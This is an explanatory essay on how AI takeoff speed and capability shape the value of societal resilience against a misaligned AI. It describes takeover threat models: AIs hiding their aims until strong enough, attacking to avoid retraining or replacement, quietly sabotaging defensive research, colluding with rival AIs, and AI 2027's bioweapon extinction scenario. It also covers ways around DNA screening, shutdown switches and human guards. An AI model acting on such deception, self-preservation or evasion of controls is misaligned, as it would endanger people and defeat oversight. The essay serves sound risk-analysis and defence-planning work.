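# How takeoff speed and AI capability change the value of civilizational resilience

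## What are takeoff speed, capability level and resilience?

Civilizational resilience is a society's capacity to withstand a disaster and recover from it. Secure software, stockpiles of masks and backup food supplies all add to it. Part of the recent interest in resilience comes from worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think a future AI system could turn against people and do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a world war. Some fear an existential catastrophe, in which everyone dies or people permanently lose control of their future.

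A funder who wants to lower this risk can pay for resilience or for alignment research, which is work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment research is meant to keep an AI from ever attacking, while resilience is meant to make an attack fail or at least leave a society that can rebuild. Which does more good per dollar depends a great deal on how quickly AI grows in ability and how capable it is when it first acts against people. Backup radios are of some use against a rogue program that knocks out the phone network, but it is hard to see how they would help against a system that can outthink every government on Earth.

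### Misaligned AI and the feedback loop

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This is not always dangerous, since a chatbot that flatters people to win good ratings is misaligned only in a small way. The danger depends on how well the AI can act on those goals. Superintelligence is the extreme of that ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes it as cognitive ability substantially above human performance in virtually all domains.

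AI might get there quickly because AI research is itself a cognitive task, so a better AI can help to build the next one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this loop a simple form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the book, has the formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so the higher it is, the less a given amount of effort achieves. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and every gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next gain. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in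 proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. A good part of the disagreement over takeoff is therefore about recalcitrance.

The feedback loop is weak before crossover. The same notes give the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did most of a laboratory's research would speed up the laboratory's next improvement much more.

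### How to measure takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People measure it in different ways, so the same future can count as slow by one measure and fast by another.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. These classes are hard to apply because, as AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* points out, the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use only two classes, with fast takeoffs happening over months, weeks or days and slow ones over years or decades. Their distinction is probably more useful for questions about resilience, because governments rarely fund and build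 much in under a year. Under it, a three-year takeoff, which Bostrom would call moderate, counts as slow.

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, roughly the recent pace, the world economy needs about 23 years to double.

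AI Impacts looked for historical growth that was faster than slow in Christiano's sense, meaning that output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled within four times as many years. It found two apparent cases, both ancient, so the Industrial Revolution counts as slow. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, but had never before doubled within four thousand years. Growth was probably also too fast to count as slow between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse.

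Christiano's test can mislead because AI's effect on economic output can lag well behind what AI is able to do. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, AI accounts for 0.2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then rises by about 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 145% in the third. It has doubled within a year with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff fails the test for "slow" even though the AI part grew at a steady rate.

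Tom Davidson, who built a model of takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023, avoids this by measuring AI's ability directly. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Because he counts what AI could readily do, companies that are slow to use it don't affect the measure. The measure ends when AI is as good as a human professional. The time from then to superintelligence needs a separate estimate, and that period may matter most to anyone trying to defend against superintelligence.

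More recent work defines takeoff by what AI can do in the laboratory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts takeoff with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends it with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The paper's model assumes this takes 18 months at full speed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish takeoff, meaning how fast AI's abilities improve, from diffusion, meaning how fast those abilities change the economy. If takeoff were rapid and diffusion slow, people outside the laboratories would have little warning.

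Timelines are forecasts of when takeoff starts, which is separate from how long it lasts. Takeoff could start next year and take a decade, or start in 2045 and be over in a month. Sarma and colleagues note that even forecasts that human-level AI will arrive very early can be consistent with a gradual takeoff. For a funder, timelines determine how much anyone can build before takeoff, while more can still be done during takeoff if it is slow.

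### Capability level and decisive strategic advantage

Capability level is how much an AI system can do when it first acts against people, relative to everyone who might oppose it. For example, an AI that writes better malicious code than any human hacker is a serious threat when computers are badly defended, but much less of one when the defenders have equally good AI.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

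Speed helps to produce such a lead. Bostrom's historical examples have leading projects a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose an AI laboratory is six months ahead. If takeoff lasts one month, its AI is superintelligent five months before the runner-up's takeoff has even begun. If takeoff lasts five years, the runner-up is going through much the same stages half a year later, and so, perhaps, are several others. (Half a year can still be a wide gap if progress is very steep towards the end.)

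But a fast takeoff can happen without giving anyone a strategic advantage. Grace notes that AI systems could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people control different copies. Christiano, in a guest section of her notes, doubted that a single project would pull so far ahead. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Larger budgets have reduced the jump needed since 2014. A company spending $100 billion a year would need only about a hundredfold jump, and Sarma and colleagues put the combined yearly AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion.

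*Against racing to AGI* (2025) mentions two other obstacles. Comparatively slow progress in robotics could delay the manufacture of new weapons, and a huge lead in capability is unlikely to last if well-resourced rivals can steal the leader's model.

### Three scenario bands

Takeoff speed and capability level form a grid with four cells, and three scenario bands cover them. Each band is a group of AI futures similar enough to share one estimate of what each kind of spending achieves.

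| | When it first tries to seize power, the AI is too weak to win outright | When it first tries to seize power, the AI is strong enough that it could win |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow: takeoff lasts years** | Limited rogue AI | Slow takeoff |
| **Fast: takeoff lasts days to months** | Limited rogue AI | Fast takeoff with decisive advantage |

Limited rogue AI is the band in which misaligned systems do serious harm but cannot win outright. It fills the whole left-hand column because an attacker can be weak whether AI in general is improving slowly or fast. In the slow takeoff band, AI passes human level over years and several actors stay close to the leader. A rogue AI in this band may be very strong, but it faces strong opponents, some with AI of their own. Fast takeoff with decisive advantage is the band in which one system or group of systems outgrows all opposition within days to months.

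The band depends on the situation when an AI first tries to seize power. For example, if a moderately capable system copies itself onto stolen servers in the second year of a slow takeoff and tries to blackmail a government into handing over control, that is a case of limited rogue AI, even if superintelligence arrives ten years later. The first attempt is a sensible dividing line because it is when the defences face a real attack, and because after a failed attempt people would know what they were dealing with and would presumably spend their money differently.

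Sorting cases this way makes the AI's patience important. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI that hides its aims until it judges that it has enough power to pursue them despite human resistance, then turns on people. An AI that judged this well would never make a hopeless attempt, so its case would belong in the right-hand column. Weak attempts come from systems that misjudge their chances, or that expect their developers to retrain or replace them soon and would rather risk failure than wait.

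Some futures don't fit the grid well. For example, two rival superintelligences might emerge in the same month and oppose each other, so that takeoff would be fast but nobody would have a decisive advantage. If they joined forces against people, they would count as one group, and the case would belong in the bottom right cell.

### What counts as resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "societal resilience" to mean how well a society's systems can withstand a shock, absorb the harm, recover and adapt. To compare resilience with alignment research, it helps to distinguish three functions that a resilience measure can serve.

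Resilience can block an attack, limit the damage from one that gets through, or speed recovery. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can block an attack by stopping people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus, and software without exploitable vulnerabilities can keep intruders out. Protective masks limit the damage in a pandemic. Spare electrical transformers and plans for growing food after trade collapses speed recovery. Some measures serve more than one purpose. For example, a backup communications network keeps hospitals working during an attack and helps with rebuilding later. It is useful to distinguish these purposes because they depend on different conditions. In particular, recovery requires the attack to end, and an AI that has won does not go away as an epidemic does.

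Society may also need resilience to its own response to a rogue AI. To stop the AI, a government might have to switch off data centres, or parts of the internet or the power grid, and the shutdown could itself do terrible harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore separates measures that keep it possible to regain control of an AI from measures that let society survive the emergency response. If a country can function for a month without the internet, its government is more able to shut the internet down in an emergency.

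*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes societal resilience, which covers the world around the AI, from technical methods for developing safe systems and from control, which means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested, with a few exceptions such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks.

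### Switch variables

A switch variable is an input that reverses the ranking of two options when it moves within its plausible range. When a household is deciding whether to rent or buy a home, most considerations only make the better option somewhat better or worse, but the length of stay can change which option is better. Buying has large one-off costs, so a family that will move in two years should usually rent, while one that will stay for fifteen should often buy. If the family doesn't know which it will do, the length of stay is a switch variable.

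An input can matter a lot without being a switch variable. If AI were twice as dangerous in every band, alignment research and resilience would both become more valuable, but whichever ranked first might well stay first. Takeoff speed and capability level are better candidates because they may change the value of resilience much more than that of alignment research. Two funders who agree on the total danger and on what each kind of spending achieves in each band could then still rank alignment research and resilience in opposite orders, because they disagree about which band is likely.

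## Why might resilience achieve almost nothing against a fast takeoff?

Some researchers think resilience would hardly matter if one AI system became more powerful than all its opponents within months. When a survey asked how societies could become more resilient to AI, David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

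The case for this view has five premises. Some depend on takeoff speed, and others on how capable the AI is when it acts.

| Premise | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| A small lead in AI can grow into overwhelming power | Speed |
| Defences take years to build, so only those already in place count | Speed |
| An intelligent attacker looks for the gap in the defences | Capability |
| If people block one route, the attacker finds another | Capability |
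| People cannot recover while the attacker is still active | Capability, and what the AI is trying to do |

Only the premises about leads and building times depend on a fast takeoff. The rest would apply equally to a superintelligence that took twenty years to arrive, as long as it ended up far enough ahead of everyone else, which may be possible. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that gradual progress could still let one group take over the world. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of his main arguments and gave an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

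### Can a small lead grow into dominance?

Suppose two AI laboratories follow the same path and one is six months ahead. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how quickly capability doubles:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every six months, a leader who is six months ahead has an AI twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so it isn't clear what that would mean in a fight. One rough picture is an army of hackers as skilled as the defenders' but 64 times as large.

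As long as the doubling time stays the same, so does the ratio. For a lead to grow, progress has to speed up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains this with economies. Two countries that both grow at 3% a year keep the same relative size forever. But if AI lets a country turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, then larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. The essay uses this formula for an economy that starts at size Y₀:

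Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

For example, let one economy start at size 2 and another at size 1, with k = 0.05 per year. The larger economy is twice the size of the smaller one at first, three times after five years, six times after eight years and eleven times after nine. (In the tenth year the formula sends the larger economy to infinity, so no real economy could follow it all the way.)

AI research might speed up in a similar way. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, cites estimates that improvements in AI software are currently equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could cut this to one or two months. A six-month lead would then be equivalent to having 8 to 64 times as much computing power. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes such a race. The leading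 American company's AI speeds up its research 25-fold, while its Chinese rival manages 10-fold, so the American lead grows each month by 15 months' worth of research at the ordinary pace. The rival is two months behind in the summer of 2027 and three months behind by November.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the strongest form of this idea, the belief that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI systems alone set the pace of AI research. There are several reasons to doubt this.

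A decisive advantage may require a very large gap in capability. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that, on an imaginary scale of capability levels, an AI at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing the leader's work. The same paper puts AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced states, and argues that no quick fix could get them to level four or five within a few months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that spying and leaking happen at human speed. If the leader is moving at 100 times the normal pace and a stolen idea takes a month to reach a rival, the leader will have done about eight years of work by then. Theft would therefore do much less to keep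 rivals close in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

To test how a lead grows, Sytsma simulated a leading economy and a following one thousands of times under widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how easily capital could move. But even when AI improved itself, this took about ten years on average, far longer than the days or months of a fast takeoff. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Income is also an imperfect guide to danger, because an AI could be far better than its opponents at hacking or strategy long before it was a hundred times as rich.

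A rogue AI would also start with few resources. Forethought notes that a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries formed a trading bloc. An AI that had just escaped from a laboratory would control far less than 25%. To get ahead, it would have to become smarter or take control of an economy that people had already built.

Becoming smarter may not be enough if the AI needs new physical technology. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares two simulations that differ only in how hard useful actions are to find. In the easier one, greater intelligence made progress only 1.8 times as fast, because even an agent that acted at random soon found something useful. Intelligence helps much more when there are many misleading possibilities, but then the AI has to test them, and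 physical experiments take time. An AI could avoid some of this delay by using weapons that already exist.

A growing lead seems a plausible route to dominance, but far from a guaranteed one. The case for it is strongest where an AI needs only software.

### Which defences would be ready in time?

Physical defences are slow to build. Sytsma gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 15 months to 5.5 years for data centres. There is no reason to expect a hardened power grid or a network of vaccine plants to be much quicker. If takeoff lasted three months, a government that started building on the first day would still be far from finished when it ended.

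The government might not start preparing on the first day of a takeoff, because people outside the laboratories may have little warning. In AI 2027, an AI can do the job of the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December. The public first learns of the dangerous system from a leaked memo in October, and December is probably the last month when people could have kept control. Two months is enough time to patch some software and rehearse shutting down data centres, but not to build anything large.

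A late response may also have little effect. Sytsma tested interventions in the simulations when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The strongest package, which restricted chips, supply chains and new infrastructure, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the runs with it. This is because the restrictions mostly act on hardware and deployment, while the AI's own research keeps widening the gap.

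However, this premise only limits *when* people can usefully spend money on resilience. If takeoff starts in 2035, a funder who starts paying for secure software and mask stockpiles in 2026 has nine years to complete them. The premise is a serious problem for funders who plan to wait for a clear warning, and for everyone if takeoff is about to start.

An AI that waits before attacking would give people more time, though they might not be able to use it well. In AI 2027, the AI attacks in mid-2030, about two and a half years after superintelligence. By then governments depend on the AI's advice and it has designed much of their military equipment, so it would be hard for them to prepare a defence against it.

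### An attacker that looks for the gap

A solar storm hits the protected and unprotected parts of a power grid alike, so if engineers protect 90% of the transformers, they will probably prevent something like 90% of the damage. But a hacker who wants to bring down the grid will look for the other 10%, and may be able to do most of the damage from there.

For an AI takeover, this leads to what some writers on AI defence call the *single domain theorem*. A domain is an area of conflict such as hacking, biological weapons or the manipulation of people. Under the theorem, the whole defence fails if an attacker can beat the defenders in one domain and winning that domain is sufficient for taking over the world. This is a warning about the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, in which people stack several imperfect layers of protection and hope that the holes don't line up. Even ten layers between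 an AI and a biological weapon won't prevent a takeover if the AI can succeed by seizing missiles.

As a simple model, suppose an AI can try ten routes to takeover, so people stay in control only if they block every one. If each route has an independent 50% chance of being blocked, people keep control with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a funder then pays to make one route 99% secure, that probability rises to about 0.2%. Closing one route almost completely has reduced the risk of takeover by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

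If the other nine routes were each 95% secure, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from about 32% to 62%. Each defence against an intelligent attacker is worth much more when the others are already good. A small budget therefore achieves little in a badly defended world, but a very large programme could achieve more than the results of small projects suggest.

The model is probably too pessimistic because it lets the AI try every route. A failed attempt to steal a pathogen might lead people to discover the AI and switch it off. An AI that got only one attempt and couldn't tell which routes were open would be much less likely to succeed. But telling which routes are open and hiding failed attempts are a large part of being more capable.

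The single domain theorem is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. The disagreement is about whether any one domain is sufficient for an AI to take control. Even a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not by itself put an AI in control of the survivors.

### What happens when people block a route?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. After considering two examples, they conclude that even if people identified the most dangerous routes, an enormous effort to close them would almost certainly fail.

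An AI might be able to get around the screening of DNA orders. If only American companies have to screen orders, it could pay a laboratory in another country to fill one. Checking orders against a list of known viruses would also miss a new virus. A more advanced check might catch new viruses, but the AI could look for ways to fool it.

The other example is internet security. Companies can already use AI to find and fix flaws in software, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fix the shallow problems and leave deeper ones. They note that foreign spies have been able to listen to American officials' calls through weaknesses in the telephone network that regulators have struggled to fix. They think an AI that could secure the entire internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

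Even if both efforts succeeded, the AI could buy robots and have them build a private biology laboratory, or it could start a religion and ask its followers for help. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely use a route that nobody has thought of. They argue that a superintelligence can do harm through any channel that lets it do good.

The examples show that closing a route is difficult and that other routes would remain, but not that the other routes are just as good for the AI. A private laboratory takes time to build and needs deliveries, and a religion needs followers who keep secrets. If screening forces an AI to spend an extra six months on preparations, people have six more months to notice it. That could determine whether an AI only slightly ahead of its opponents succeeds, though it may be a minor inconvenience for one that is far ahead. The possibility of an unforeseen route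 is harder to weigh, since no defence could rule it out. It is a good reason not to be confident in any list of routes, but it doesn't indicate how likely the AI is to find a route that isn't on the list.

### Can people recover if the threat doesn't end?

Stored food and other recovery measures help only once the attack is over. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the attack goes on until nobody is left. American officials decide to keep using an AI that shows signs of misalignment, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI's successor later makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI, and the two arrange for a single new system to replace them both. In mid-2030 this system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and the AI then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. A few survive in bunkers and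 submarines, and drones hunt them down. (The programmer Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that such an attack would be far from certain to work if both sides had powerful AI.)

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) considers whether to build refuges, shelters from which trained people could restart civilization. He notes that several groups already have something similar. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months, and American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days. A new refuge would therefore help only if a catastrophe happened, the people inside survived, and they could then help recovery in a way that nobody outside could.

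Beckstead put runaway AI among the "overkill" scenarios, along with alien invasion, because "such forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Other work on refuges is more hopeful, but it concerns other disasters. Beckstead recounts the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge with as few as 100 people could significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) also studied how a small isolated population could survive many kinds of disaster. A refuge of a hundred people might well be enough if they could eventually leave it.

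How long survivors could hold out matters little if the AI is willing to wait. The private shelters that Beckstead describes can support people for six months to five years. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human would be harder than many people assume. RAND's underlying report looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, none of these could plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to cause it, and even then they would have to overcome significant constraints. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting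 tournament who called the difficulty of killing nearly everyone perhaps the most common argument there against extinction from AI.

This is a good argument against assuming that everyone would die, but a weaker one for expecting civilization to recover. It is still an existential catastrophe if a few million people live wherever an AI allows them to and can never regain control. Stored food and seeds can lead to recovery only if something stops the AI or it leaves people alone. A refuge could be extremely valuable if a weaker AI released a pathogen and people then shut the AI down.

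### Why "nearly nothing" is not "nothing"

None of these premises shows that resilience has zero value against a fast takeoff. In AI 2027, the superintelligence could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but holds back because people could probably still switch it off. The ability to shut down data centres therefore delays a coup, although nobody in the story uses it. Krueger also accepts that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, but not to a level he considers acceptable.

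Even a small effect can be worth paying for. Suppose a funder is 95% confident that resilience is useless in this band, and thinks that otherwise a $10 billion programme would reduce the chance of catastrophe there by two percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.1 points. If takeoff has a 10% chance of falling in this band, the programme reduces total risk by 0.01 points, or one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 800,000 lives at $12,500 each, far less than rich countries routinely pay to save a life. These numbers are invented, and a more pessimistic funder could easily make the benefit a hundred times smaller. But "nearly nothing" has to mean "little compared with the alternatives", and whether alignment research does any better when takeoff is this fast is a separate question.

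The argument also assumes much of its conclusion. Defences fail by definition against an AI that has a decisive strategic advantage, but whether an AI has one depends partly on the defences. Suppose an AI's only realistic route to power is to hijack weapons through computer networks. After a fast takeoff, it may have a decisive advantage if the weapons are connected to the internet, but not if engineers disconnected them years earlier.

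## Can resilience stop an AI from gaining a decisive advantage?

The main objection to the near-zero estimate of resilience's value is that good defences, built years in advance, could keep an AI from ever gaining a decisive advantage. An AI that would otherwise have won within weeks might then have to take bigger risks or wait longer.

Vitalik Buterin made this case in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*. He accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives as quickly as in the AI 2027 scenario, and disputes only that it could then easily wipe out everyone else. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

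### Buterin's case for defence

AI 2027 ends with a biological attack, so Buterin starts with airborne disease. He thinks filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that quickly tell people they are infected, so that they stay at home, could cut it by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by 1.5. If these effects are independent, they multiply:

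4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that the total reduction in transmission is perhaps 10 to 20 times, which he says would stop even measles from spreading. A disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink, but a factor of 10 would lower it only to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. So his claim about measles holds only in the upper part of his range.

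It also needs nearly complete coverage. If air cleaning reaches only the places where half of all infections happen, and cuts transmission there to a quarter, total transmission falls only to 62.5%. That is a 1.6-fold reduction instead of a fourfold one. All the measures together then reduce transmission 7.2-fold, and each person with measles still infects about two others, so the epidemic keeps growing, though much more slowly.

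An AI could also design a virus to evade standard PCR tests, which look for known genetic sequences, so Buterin wants devices that detect unfamiliar viral sequences in the environment. He doubts that a virus could spread worldwide unnoticed if there were enough of these devices. He concedes that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. But he doesn't think either could give an AI a sudden and complete victory.

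Buterin's second argument is that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. If only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find plenty of bugs. But if everyone has one, developers can run it before releasing their software, leaving nothing for the attacker to find. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software, and in software where the hard part is working out what people want it to do. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". He admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts.

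An AI might instead persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superintelligent persuader would have the help of an only slightly weaker AI. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. He adds that if the important decisions all fall within a few years, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have such advisers.

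All of this depends on three conditions that Buterin sets out himself. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once. And it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the long argument that followed, the most damaging reply came from the commenter Abram Demski. He said that by the time of the attack in AI 2027, AI systems would be designing any new defensive technology, and the best of them would all be on the attacker's side. If a particular device could stop the takeover, those systems could fail to invent it or supply a version that didn't work.

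Tom Davidson thought people might notice if AIs deliberately held back on defensive projects. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would work. He thought some people would suspect this but would be unable to convince everyone else. He compared the situation to that of OpenAI, which has not adopted the strictest possible safeguards against concentrating power in its own hands, yet few people regard it as evil for that reason. He conceded to Lukas Finnveden that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and pushed hard for defences.

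The commenters also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still mount a successful defense. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected alignment work to add more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month gap would be fine, because an attacker would need years to build physical infrastructure. If Davidson is right, one laboratory that solves alignment could protect everyone, which is a reason not to merge all the laboratories into a single project.

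Having several AI systems offers no protection if they join forces. Finnveden expected misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson objected that any one of them could expose the others in return for a reward, and that people could use courts and contracts to make their promises credible, while the plotting AIs would have to rely on each other's word. Finnveden supported trying such deals but thought that, even if a good enough offer would work, people were less than 50% likely to make one.

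Demski's objection applies with full force only to defences that people obtain from superintelligent AI. An ultraviolet lamp that a school installs in 2027 works the same way whoever is ahead in 2030. A misaligned AI might later persuade the school to switch it off, but that would be harder than not inventing the lamp in the first place. So Buterin's case is strongest for simple defences that people can build early, and weakest for the wearable vaccine printers he imagines for 2030. The loyal adviser is somewhere in between, because it must be aligned and nearly as capable as the persuader, so this part of resilience depends on alignment research.

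However, early defences will exist only if someone builds them. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI keeps ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's measures could prevent a single strike that kills everyone, but did not agree that they could stop the AI from winning a war. For example, France might have an unhackable power grid and still lose to an army of robots from the American and Chinese economies.

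### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

In May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University turned the same idea into a plan for governments. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* defines loss of control of an AI as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An emergency plan is useful only in the extremely costly cases. Gruetzemacher proposes listing every situation in which regaining control would be impossible, then changing the world in advance so that it would be extremely costly instead.

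His examples are mostly physical. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this so that software couldn't override it. Every large power station would keep a manual shutdown switch, and restarting the station would take two people on site. Governments would also monitor equipment for engineering organisms, which would make it harder for an AI to get a weapon that gave it a decisive advantage.

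This approach has an advantage over closing routes of attack one at a time. If an AI has ten routes to power, people have to block all ten. But the AI also needs several things to operate across the world, and Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. If it needs all five, people can stop it by cutting off any one of them. If they have a 20% chance of cutting off each, and the chances are independent, the probability that they cut off at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

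The real chances are unlikely to be independent, since an AI that can deceive the operators of power stations can probably deceive those of data centres too. It could also wait until it had its own electricity supply. Even being able to cut something off may not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic responses to an AI that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. He found that none was likely to be reliable. Some cases that Gruetzemacher would count as extremely costly may therefore be impossible.

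Gruetzemacher admits that the list of situations would need constant work by many experts, and that it isn't clear which organisation could manage this. Many of the measures would also do little unless most countries adopted them. The power switches are a partial exception, because a country can install them on its own, though they would stop only systems that depend on its grid.

### What can't a superintelligence do?

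Gruetzemacher relies on the idea that some barriers hold however clever the attacker is. He takes it from two RAND papers of 2025. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, then asked whether engineers could build defences on such limits. They draw on three kinds:

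- **Computational complexity.** Some problems take so many steps that no computer could finish in time.
- **Information theory.** Nobody can work out a secret from data that contains no information about it.
- **Physics.** A program can't throw a switch that isn't connected to anything it controls.

They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan starts by finding stored keys, so Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As they assume AIvan is more capable, they add shielding against stray radio signals, then encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan has discovered new physics, they use a one-time pad, which is a list of random numbers as long as the message. They share the list in advance and use it only once, shifting each letter by the corresponding number. If AIvan intercepts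 the letter Q, the original letter is equally likely to be any letter of the alphabet. More intelligence doesn't help AIvan, because the intercepted text doesn't contain the information needed to recover the message.

AIvan could still talk someone into handing over the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure, and that a system can require several people to agree. If an AI must persuade three guards who decide independently, a 10% chance with each gives it a 0.1% chance overall, while a 90% chance with each gives it about 73%. They present all this as a hypothesis to test. They expect each layer to make an attack harder and detection more likely, but they don't expect perfect security.

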